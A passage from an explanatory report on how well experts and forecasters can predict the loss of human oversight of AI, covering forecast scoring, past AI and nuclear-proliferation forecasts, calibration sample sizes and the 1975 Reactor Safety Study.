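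Robert Aumann proved that fully rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and have common knowledge of one another's estimates and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the requirement of identical starting assumptions is a weak point in applying this result to real disputes. The sceptics in the collaboration started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. No event before 2030 could show which of these patterns is the better guide to the rest of the century.

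Different starting assumptions may not fully explain the disagreement. People also defer to friends and colleagues and dislike admitting they were wrong. Small shifts in belief are also common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said the answer was complicated.

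The result has other limits. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is wider than it would be in a random sample of experts. The concerned participants came through the study's funder and the effective altruism community, and everyone made their forecasts before capable AI agents existed. The institute's more recent panel surveys experts and superforecasters without having them debate, so it does not repeat the test. When asked in 2026 about a milder event, a single AI-driven disaster by 2050, the panel's superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than its experts. The two groups may therefore disagree mainly about extreme outcomes.

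The remaining gap shows that more discussion among the same people is unlikely to produce a reliable number. It does not show which side is right, or that the truth lies halfway between them. A health ministry might learn more by asking both sides, before a test of triage nurses, how each possible result would change their forecasts. If nurses caught nine in ten planted errors, a sceptic might conclude that hospitals can keep control, while a concerned expert might answer that the hospitals had not yet faced serious competition. They would still disagree, but the ministry would know to run its next test at a hospital under pressure to cut costs.

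## The track record of AI and long-range forecasts

If a sceptic and a concerned expert cannot persuade each other, a health ministry could ask which of them has predicted better in the past. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the loss of human oversight in triage, but people have made forecasts about AI and slow political change for decades, and some of these can now be checked.

### Scoring a forecast

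The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a regulator plants errors in the triage software of ten hospitals. A hospital fails if its staff miss most of the errors. Before the test, three forecasters estimate each hospital's chance of failing. Two hospitals fail.

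| Forecaster | Probabilities given | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% for all ten | Two of the ten fail | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% for four, 0% for six | Two of the four fail, none of the six | 0.10 |
| Carla | 90% for two, 30% for eight | Both of the two fail, none of the eight | 0.074 |

Anna knows only that about one hospital in five fails such tests. Her score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.16. She is perfectly calibrated, since she gave every hospital a 20% chance of failing and 20% of them failed, but her forecasts don't help the regulator decide where to send an inspector. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts narrow the search to four hospitals. Carla is badly calibrated, because none of her eight 30% forecasts came true, but she has the best score because she picked out the two hospitals that failed.

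A calibration curve plots the share of events that happened against the probability that the forecaster gave them. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Anna's curve is a single point on that line, so it looks flawless and hides how little she knows. The Brier score captures both qualities. If a forecaster gives the probability *f* to a group of events and a share *o* of them happen, then, averaged over all forecasts,

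Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)² + average of *o*(1 − *o*).

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, is smaller when the forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. Anna's and Ben's scores come entirely from the second term, and Carla's comes entirely from the first. Ten cases are too few to judge any of these forecasters. Even if Carla's 30% had been exactly right for each of the eight hospitals, there would have been about a 6% chance that none would fail.

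### Why most old forecasts cannot be graded

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old forecasts covering ten years or more that could show how accurate such predictions tend to be. He found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but they didn't explain whether a program that could only pass IQ tests would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check, and the actual level was about 370.

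Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can draw a calibration curve for them. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident, but very overconfident if they were 90% confident. Muehlhauser usually had no simple baseline for judging whether the predictions had been difficult. Few organisers had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. When one method did better than another, the studies could seldom show why. Muehlhauser was also unsure how closely any of these exercises resembled the forecasts his own organisation makes.

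Some of these problems remain in current AI forecasting. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Publishing the misses is commendable, but a 48% hit rate means little without the probabilities or a baseline. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided. A forecast that people will "lose meaningful control" of health care by 2035 would be as hard to grade as the one about high-IQ machines.

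### Bombs and borders over 25 years

Muehlhauser thought research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these problems. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

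The researchers asked forecasters whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, and whether their borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. They chose slow-changing variables to give the forecasters a fair chance. Thirteen people took part in 1988, when the questions covered only nuclear weapons, and 34 in 1997. The researchers classed people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject.

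The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every country the same probability of change, equal to how often change occurred, which no one could have known in advance. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Subject | Period | No change | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
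| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat both rules over 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, the experts were clearly better than the non-experts. In their 25-year forecasts, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated, so the experts' advantage came mainly from distinguishing the countries that would make declarations from those that would not, whereas Anna could not distinguish between her hospitals.

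Expertise did not improve forecasts of border changes. Border experts assigned an average probability of only 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, and accuracy declined about 2.5 times as fast as it did for forecasts about nuclear weapons. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss important facts. Oversight of triage also has a technical side, such as staffing levels and software contracts, so specialists might have an advantage in forecasting it. But a strike or a change of government could matter just as much, and specialists may be no better than anyone else at predicting those.

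The experts' success also depends on very few events. The nuclear data contain five positive outcomes over 25 years, but these come from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each count in both surveys. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they made success more likely by asking easy questions in a calm period of history.

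Many forecasters also seemed to underestimate how risk accumulates. At a constant risk, a 10% chance over five years becomes about 41% over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower figures for the later dates than a constant risk implies. They may have expected the risk to fall, or they may have stayed too close to their first answer. A panel asked to forecast triage for both 2030 and 2050 could make the same mistake.

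In 1997 the forecasters also gave probabilities for the use of nuclear weapons in combat. The proliferation experts' average for the next 25 years was 11%, and the other forecasters' was 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If a single attack had happened before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year forecasts combined against 0.73 for the others.

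For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores 2.3 and one who gave it 1% scores 4.6. Their Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.98, are much closer. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk.

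### A tournament about human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected even longer-range forecasts. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They went through four stages of discussion, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved others' forecasts.

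According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median expert gave 12% and the median superforecaster about 2%. Both events are far more extreme than a loss of human oversight. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. A smaller debate in 2023, which lasted eight weeks, had much the same result.

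By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Four questions were about mathematics problems, a broad knowledge test, reading comprehension and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On these, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

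The Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, was the biggest surprise. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores for this question would be 0.95 and 0.84, and their logarithmic scores 3.8 and 2.5. The experts were less wrong, but the four AI questions are not independent tests, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably have missed all of them.

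The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

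In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. A ministry therefore can't use these results to choose between 3% and 0.38%. The experts' better forecasts of AI test results are a reason to take their views on AI progress seriously, but predicting extinction from high test scores requires other judgements that the 38 questions did not test.

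More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at about 1% and experts at 9%.

### Forecasts made since 2024

A newer forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel went out of date almost immediately. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, so the answer to the 2026 question will be at least 33%.

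The experts' forecast was too low, but by less than it seems. A commenter on the report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five when the experts expected about two. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

LEAP also asked when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The institute now says that AI models probably match them. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's summary of the survey left out important nuance from the full report. Scoring the LEAP forecast would require the probabilities for each year.

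People who follow AI closely have been more accurate over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
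|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
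| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was the least accurate of the financial and technical forecasts. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, as the true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who knew that rate and expected it to triple would have predicted only $19 billion.

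The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to measure skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category during the year. A forecast about oversight could also become impossible to score if a regulator stopped running the test meant to settle it.

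On most measures, AI has progressed more slowly than in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's creators at the AI Futures Project, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months. In the scenario, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 the project put the pace nearer to 75%, which would move this period to about August 2027 through the end of 2028.

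These grades depend on the authors' own choices. Their first estimate averaged the predictions by category. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave 75% from the same data, but seven of them concerned computing power. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the project's model, or 66% of the pace in a graph that the project had published with an error. Most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including that AI personal assistants would struggle to become popular, but a good grade for 2025 is only weak evidence for the scenario's later and more dramatic claims about human control.

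Some forecasts have changed before their outcomes could be checked. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved from 2027 to August 2028 within a year, so the expected wait did not get shorter. Over a longer period, the site's forecasts moved earlier, and much faster. Sarma and colleagues report that its forecasts for general AI went from about 50 years away to about five.

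The slip may not mean that forecasters had become less impressed by AI. The question requires a single system to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and master the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Developers could build systems that transform hospitals without anyone putting one through all four tests, and the date would then keep slipping even as AI improved.

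### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on deployment?

Given these results, a simple correction might be to expect AI to pass tests sooner than forecasters say and organisations to adopt it later. For the triage question, these two adjustments would move the forecast date in opposite directions. If AI becomes capable enough two years earlier than expected but hospitals take five years longer to hand over decisions, the loss of oversight would come three years later than forecast.

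Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. The 2022 tournament and the LEAP coding question both produced estimates that were far too low, and METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons was also too cautious. Respondents to the 2025 survey were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, a software test on which *AI 2027* was also too high. Older forecasts were too optimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Adding a fixed correction to every benchmark forecast would therefore make some of them worse.

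The best-known predictions about AI deployment support the hypothesis that people overestimate how fast new technology spreads. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was far too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but there were none. Both predictions are famous because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such predictions go wrong, and Musk was also promoting his own product. The errors about hydrogen and carbon removal are better evidence because the forecasters committed in advance to answering questions they had not chosen. But those technologies need factories and cheap electricity, while a hospital may be able to turn on new software in an afternoon.

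AI revenue is the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. Respondents to the 2025 survey were unusually optimistic about AI, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue. *AI 2027* predicted $18 billion for OpenAI alone, and the company reached about $20 billion. But revenue figures combine programmers' subscriptions with hospitals' contracts, and they don't show whether anyone still checks the software's decisions.

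Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, and this error matters more for oversight. They expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Sceptics about AI risk often expect society to react to early harm. If the public becomes worried more slowly than forecasters assume, hospitals may face less pressure to keep clinicians in charge. This was one poll question in one year, before the hacking incidents of 2026, so it is weak evidence about how people will react to a serious failure.

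The hypothesis therefore holds for some forecasters and some technologies, but not reliably enough to justify adjusting a forecast date for the loss of oversight. Epoch AI suggests that the survey's respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. They still had past revenue figures and opinion polls, whereas a forecaster estimating how many triage errors nurses will catch in 2035 has no figure even for this year.

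## Why these probabilities cannot yet be calibrated

Suppose a panel gives a 5% chance that a country's hospitals will lose effective human review of triage by the end of 2035. One outcome cannot show whether the panel is well calibrated, because checking calibration requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. Weather forecasters collect enough of these within months. Nobody can yet do so for the loss of human oversight, and waiting would remove only some of the obstacles.

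### How many outcomes a check needs

Suppose the panel has given 5% to many separate events, and a critic believes that such events really happen 10% of the time. An auditor wants a test that sides with the critic in at most 5% of cases if the panel is right, and in 80% of cases if the critic is right. The usual approximation for the number of independent outcomes is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 149.

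The square roots measure how much single outcomes vary at each rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 150 forecasts, the auditor would expect seven or eight events if the panel is right and 15 if the critic is, and would side with the critic if there were 12 or more. Because events come in whole numbers, an exact calculation gives a slightly higher figure, about 170 forecasts. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 800 forecasts.

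The triage question will resolve once per country, at the end of 2035. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar problem with human-level AI, which can arrive only once and has not arrived, so no forecast of its date has come true.

Fewer outcomes are needed to tell which forecaster is right when forecasters disagree widely. One forecaster might give three unrelated events a 1% chance each, while another gives them 50% each. The chance that at least one of the events happens is 3% if the low figure is right and 88% if the high one is. Three outcomes could therefore discredit one of these forecasters, but a ministry choosing between estimates of 5% and 10% would still need about 150.

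### Many countries, few suppliers

Asking about five sectors in 30 countries would give a forecaster 150 outcomes, but those outcomes would be linked. Hospitals and banks in all those countries buy AI models from the same few companies, and a recession or a change in American policy would affect most of them at once. These links make it harder to check any forecast afterwards. This problem is separate from that of linked inputs, which make a risk model's range too narrow.

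If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, then *n* forecasts contain only as much information about the true rate as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 sounds small. For events with a 5% probability, it means that if Danish hospitals lose oversight, the chance for Portuguese banks rises from 5% to 14.5%. The 150 forecasts are then worth about nine independent ones. Adding more countries would hardly help, because the formula can never give more than 1/ρ, which in this case is ten. Even at a correlation of 0.01, where one loss raises the chance of another from 5% to just under 6%, the limit is 100.

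Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by making their forecasts conditional on the shared cause. For example, they could estimate which hospitals will lose effective review if one supplier dominates the market by 2030. If that happens, much of the remaining difference between hospitals will come from local staffing and training, so their outcomes will be closer to independent. Forecasters could then check whether they can tell well-run hospitals from badly run ones, but they would still have only one outcome against which to check their forecast of the supplier's dominance.

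### A loss without a date

Suppose triage nurses catch 90% of planted errors in 2026 and the share falls by five percentage points a year. If losing oversight means catching fewer than 70%, oversight is lost around 2030. With a limit of 50% it is lost around 2034, and with 30% around 2038. Two people could predict the same decline, and one would be right and the other wrong about whether oversight would be lost by the end of 2035, because they had different limits in mind.

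Measurement adds more uncertainty. A test with 100 planted errors has a margin of about ten percentage points either way when the true share caught is near 50%. If that share falls by five points a year, the margin equals about two years of decline.

Writing the limit into the question prevents later arguments about it. Forecasters could also predict the share of errors that nurses will catch each year, which would give them regular results to check instead of a single date. Both solutions require measurement, and the people best placed to do it may be those whose oversight has weakened. Suppose a hospital's software makes 100 serious errors a year, and staff notice and report 80. A few years later it makes 200, and staff still notice and report 80. The hospital's records look unchanged, although the share of errors that staff notice has fallen from 80% to 40% and the number they miss has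 risen from 20 to 120.

Planted errors avoid this problem, because the tester knows how many there are. But the tester also has to know the correct category for each simulated patient. If the regulator lost its own clinicians and used the hospitals' AI model to mark the test, it could miss the same errors as the nurses.

### From short questions to long ones

Forecasters get most of their practice on questions that resolve within a year or two. Sarma and colleagues warn that a person may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will score above 90% on a named test by a set date, but badly calibrated on when AI will reach human level. The second question has a longer time horizon and is less precisely defined, and each difference causes a separate problem.

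Forecasting skill can last for decades on some subjects if the question is precise. In Philip Tetlock's long-range study, specialists in nuclear proliferation still beat simple rules after 25 years, although forecasts about borders lost accuracy much faster. No comparable evidence exists for vague questions, because nobody can grade the answers.

It is also unclear whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who have technical knowledge, or to superforecasters, who have practice at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for favoring either group. At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, some participants thought good generalists could match specialists on certain estimates. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether this is true of technical questions, such as how much a given AI capability would help with one step of a cyberattack.

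Sarma and colleagues also cite an older finding that experts' predictions of when AI will arrive are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Language models did the primary drafting of their report, so its factual claims need checking against the originals. The quotation accurately gives the conclusion that Armstrong and Sotala (2012) drew from 95 predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison between experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet, so half of the claim fails.

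The column they used to identify experts apparently recorded how each person had reached the prediction. It marked 62 predictions as based on "expert authority", and they treated the other 33 as coming from "non-experts". At least five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post with the same title as Grace's, confirmed the mistake and credited the open data for its discovery. RAND published the claim about ten years after this correction.

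The correction does not show that experts predict better, nor does it address the comparison with past failed predictions. It also does not affect Sarma and colleagues' main argument about calibration, which depends on the lack of outcomes to check forecasts against. But their report is not good evidence that expertise in AI makes no difference.

### Warnings that people act on

Suppose a panel gives each of 50 hospitals a 20% chance of losing effective review, so it expects ten to do so. The regulator responds by sending inspectors, which halves the risk. About five hospitals then lose effective review, and the panel appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, even if it was right about what would have happened without the inspectors.

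The millennium bug shows how hard it is to judge such cases afterwards. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might have misread the year 2000, and little went wrong. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had spent much less and also had few serious failures. That suggests some of the work was unnecessary, but those countries also used software that companies had repaired elsewhere.

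A forecast can also help make itself true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady pace. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to that pace. Forecasts of automated triage could work the same way if they lead hospitals to stop training nurses to do triage.

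Forecasters can respond by giving two probabilities, one if the regulator acts and one if it doesn't. Normally only one of these can be checked, because only one of the two happens. With 50 hospitals, however, the regulator could inspect 25 chosen at random and compare them with the rest, which would test both forecasts. This would not work for a national law, because there is only one country to pass it in.

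### Who becomes a forecaster

Suppose 10% of computer scientists think that AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and the other 90% put the chance at 1%. The average for the whole profession is 5.9%. If the worried group are nine times as likely to work on AI risk, they will make up half of that field, and its average will be 25.5%. The difference would come entirely from people's choice of career. People who think a risk is negligible seldom spend years studying it, so organisers looking for experts on that risk will find few of them.

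Armstrong's reworking of the 95 predictions, which Grace published with her correction, fits this pattern. Among researchers who worked specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions put its arrival ten to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Only 8% of the specialists' predictions put it more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% for other AI researchers and 50% for the third group. The specialists may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed soon, or they may have known more. The data are sparse and don't show which explanation is right.

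Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI companies share networks and incentives, which can lead both to make the same errors. Superforecasters are instead selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. If most of the questions they answered there ended without anything dramatic happening, this selection may favour people who expect little change.

Surveying a random sample of an entire profession reduces the first kind of bias if most of those invited respond. Organisers could also survey students before they choose a speciality and again ten years later, to see how much the work itself changed their minds. Either method would show how selection affects the average, but not which group's estimate is correct.

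### What nuclear engineers could count

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not yet happened in a commercial reactor. Earlier estimates had differed widely. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

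The resulting Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, broke a reactor down into pumps, valves and other parts, estimated how often each would fail, and combined the figures to get the chance of a core melt. Its estimate was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. The team had studied only two reactors in detail but applied the results to about 100.

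Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They praised the method but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain, however, that the study had understated its uncertainty. They blamed sparse data, doubtful statistics and poor treatment of failures with a common cause.

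In one example, Lewis and colleagues criticised the study's estimate of the chance that three neighbouring control rods would fail together, writing that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the three fail independently, the chance that all fail is one in a trillion. If one in every hundred single-rod failures disables all three, it is one in a million. The study took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion, without good reason to think that this was the true value. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

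Operating experience was too short to confirm the study's estimate. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record puts the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk per reactor at about 3/300, or 1%, which is 200 times the study's estimate. The evidence that the risk was any lower came from the model. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

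The study's defenders disagreed mainly about how much it had understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, but that its error bounds were too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a *Nuclear Technology* paper named after the study's report number, cites an industry report which accepted that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow, though not necessarily "greatly".

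In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the review's findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress, the commission said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method (Hendrie, 1979). The commission also told its staff to acknowledge how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below the limits set by experience.

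Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect this. The model was therefore useful for ranking dangers, even though nobody could trust its overall probability.

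The accidents since then allow a rough check. Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implies about one core melt. Five large reactors have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, which is a rate of one in 4,000 reactor-years. If the five were independent, the chance of at least that many at the study's rate would be about 0.4%, which is strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

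But a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Counting them as one accident gives three accidents overall, or one in about 6,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from one in 2,300 to one in 32,000. That interval includes the study's estimate, and if the estimate were correct, the chance of at least three accidents would be about 8%. Chernobyl also had a very different design from the American reactors in the study, and some counts add partial melts in early or experimental reactors. After half a century of operation, any assessment of the study's estimate still depends on which accidents to count and whether they are independent.

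People who forecast the loss of human oversight have much less to work with.

| What a modeller needs | Reactors in the late 1970s | Human oversight of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time at risk | Several hundred reactor-years | No agreed unit: years, hospitals or decisions |
| Failure rates of parts | Records for pumps, valves and control rods, some of them sparse | A few experiments on whether people catch wrong advice |
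| Near misses | Faults found in routine tests and inspections | Patchy and mostly voluntary reports |
| A stable system | The same plant runs for decades | Suppliers can replace a model within months |
| A list of possible failures | Long but incomplete, based on the plant's design | Open-ended, because the software does many tasks |

Data on how individual parts fail can correct a risk model even when no disaster has occurred. A test at a German reactor found the emergency shutdown system out of order, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. Lewis and colleagues allowed for how often operators tested and needed such systems, and calculated a chance of failure per emergency four to five times the 1975 study's figure. Engineers can also use a risk model to judge how serious a real fault was. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*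 explains this with the example of a broken emergency pump. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated the 1975 study in a 1989 draft covering five plants, and this time it commissioned a peer review.

Jackson and colleagues explain why these methods transfer badly to AI. The methods rely on engineers being able to list most failures in advance, but language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Records of near misses are also poor. Nobody can validate a model of an AI catastrophe without comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid.

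Lewis and colleagues worried about major errors in expert judgement only where nobody had any experience, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. They noted that the final betting odds at racecourses match the results remarkably well over time, because bettors have seen thousands of races. In a forecast about oversight, most of the important steps are ones that nobody has experienced.

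### Weighting experts by test questions

Weather forecasters can combine several models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and Jackson and colleagues note that this has produced calibrated probabilities. This approach requires a steady supply of outcomes. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a similar method for weighting experts, using test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know.

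For each question, experts give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. The method scores how plausible an expert's results would be if the stated ranges were right. It multiplies that score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so an expert cannot score well just by giving very wide ranges.

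Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and the truth falls into her four ranges one, four, four and one times, respectively. Her calibration score is about 0.83 out of 1. A colleague's counts are three, three, two and two, so the truth lies outside his 90% ranges half the time, and his score is about 0.014. Before adjusting for how narrow their ranges are, she would get about 60 times his weight. Many analysts would exclude him altogether.

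For triage, the test questions could be about how many planted errors nurses caught at particular hospitals last month. The answers would show which experts are far too sure of themselves, which helps when a panel's average depends on a few extreme opinions. In checks on past studies, weighting experts by their performance on some of the test questions has usually given better answers to the remaining questions than weighting them equally.

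That success came on questions that somebody could already answer. An expert may know exactly how nurses perform today and still misjudge what hospital managers will do in 2034. Ten questions are also far too few to tell whether her 5% forecasts should have been 10%. The method can test whether an expert understands present conditions and admits uncertainty about them, but it cannot validate her forecast for 2035.

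### Scoring forecasters against one another

In 2021 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can settle in time. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate teams, ask each team to predict the other's median answer, and reward the closest predictions most. If each team expects the other to reason carefully, it should do best by looking for the most accurate answer, because the teams have no other obvious number to agree on.

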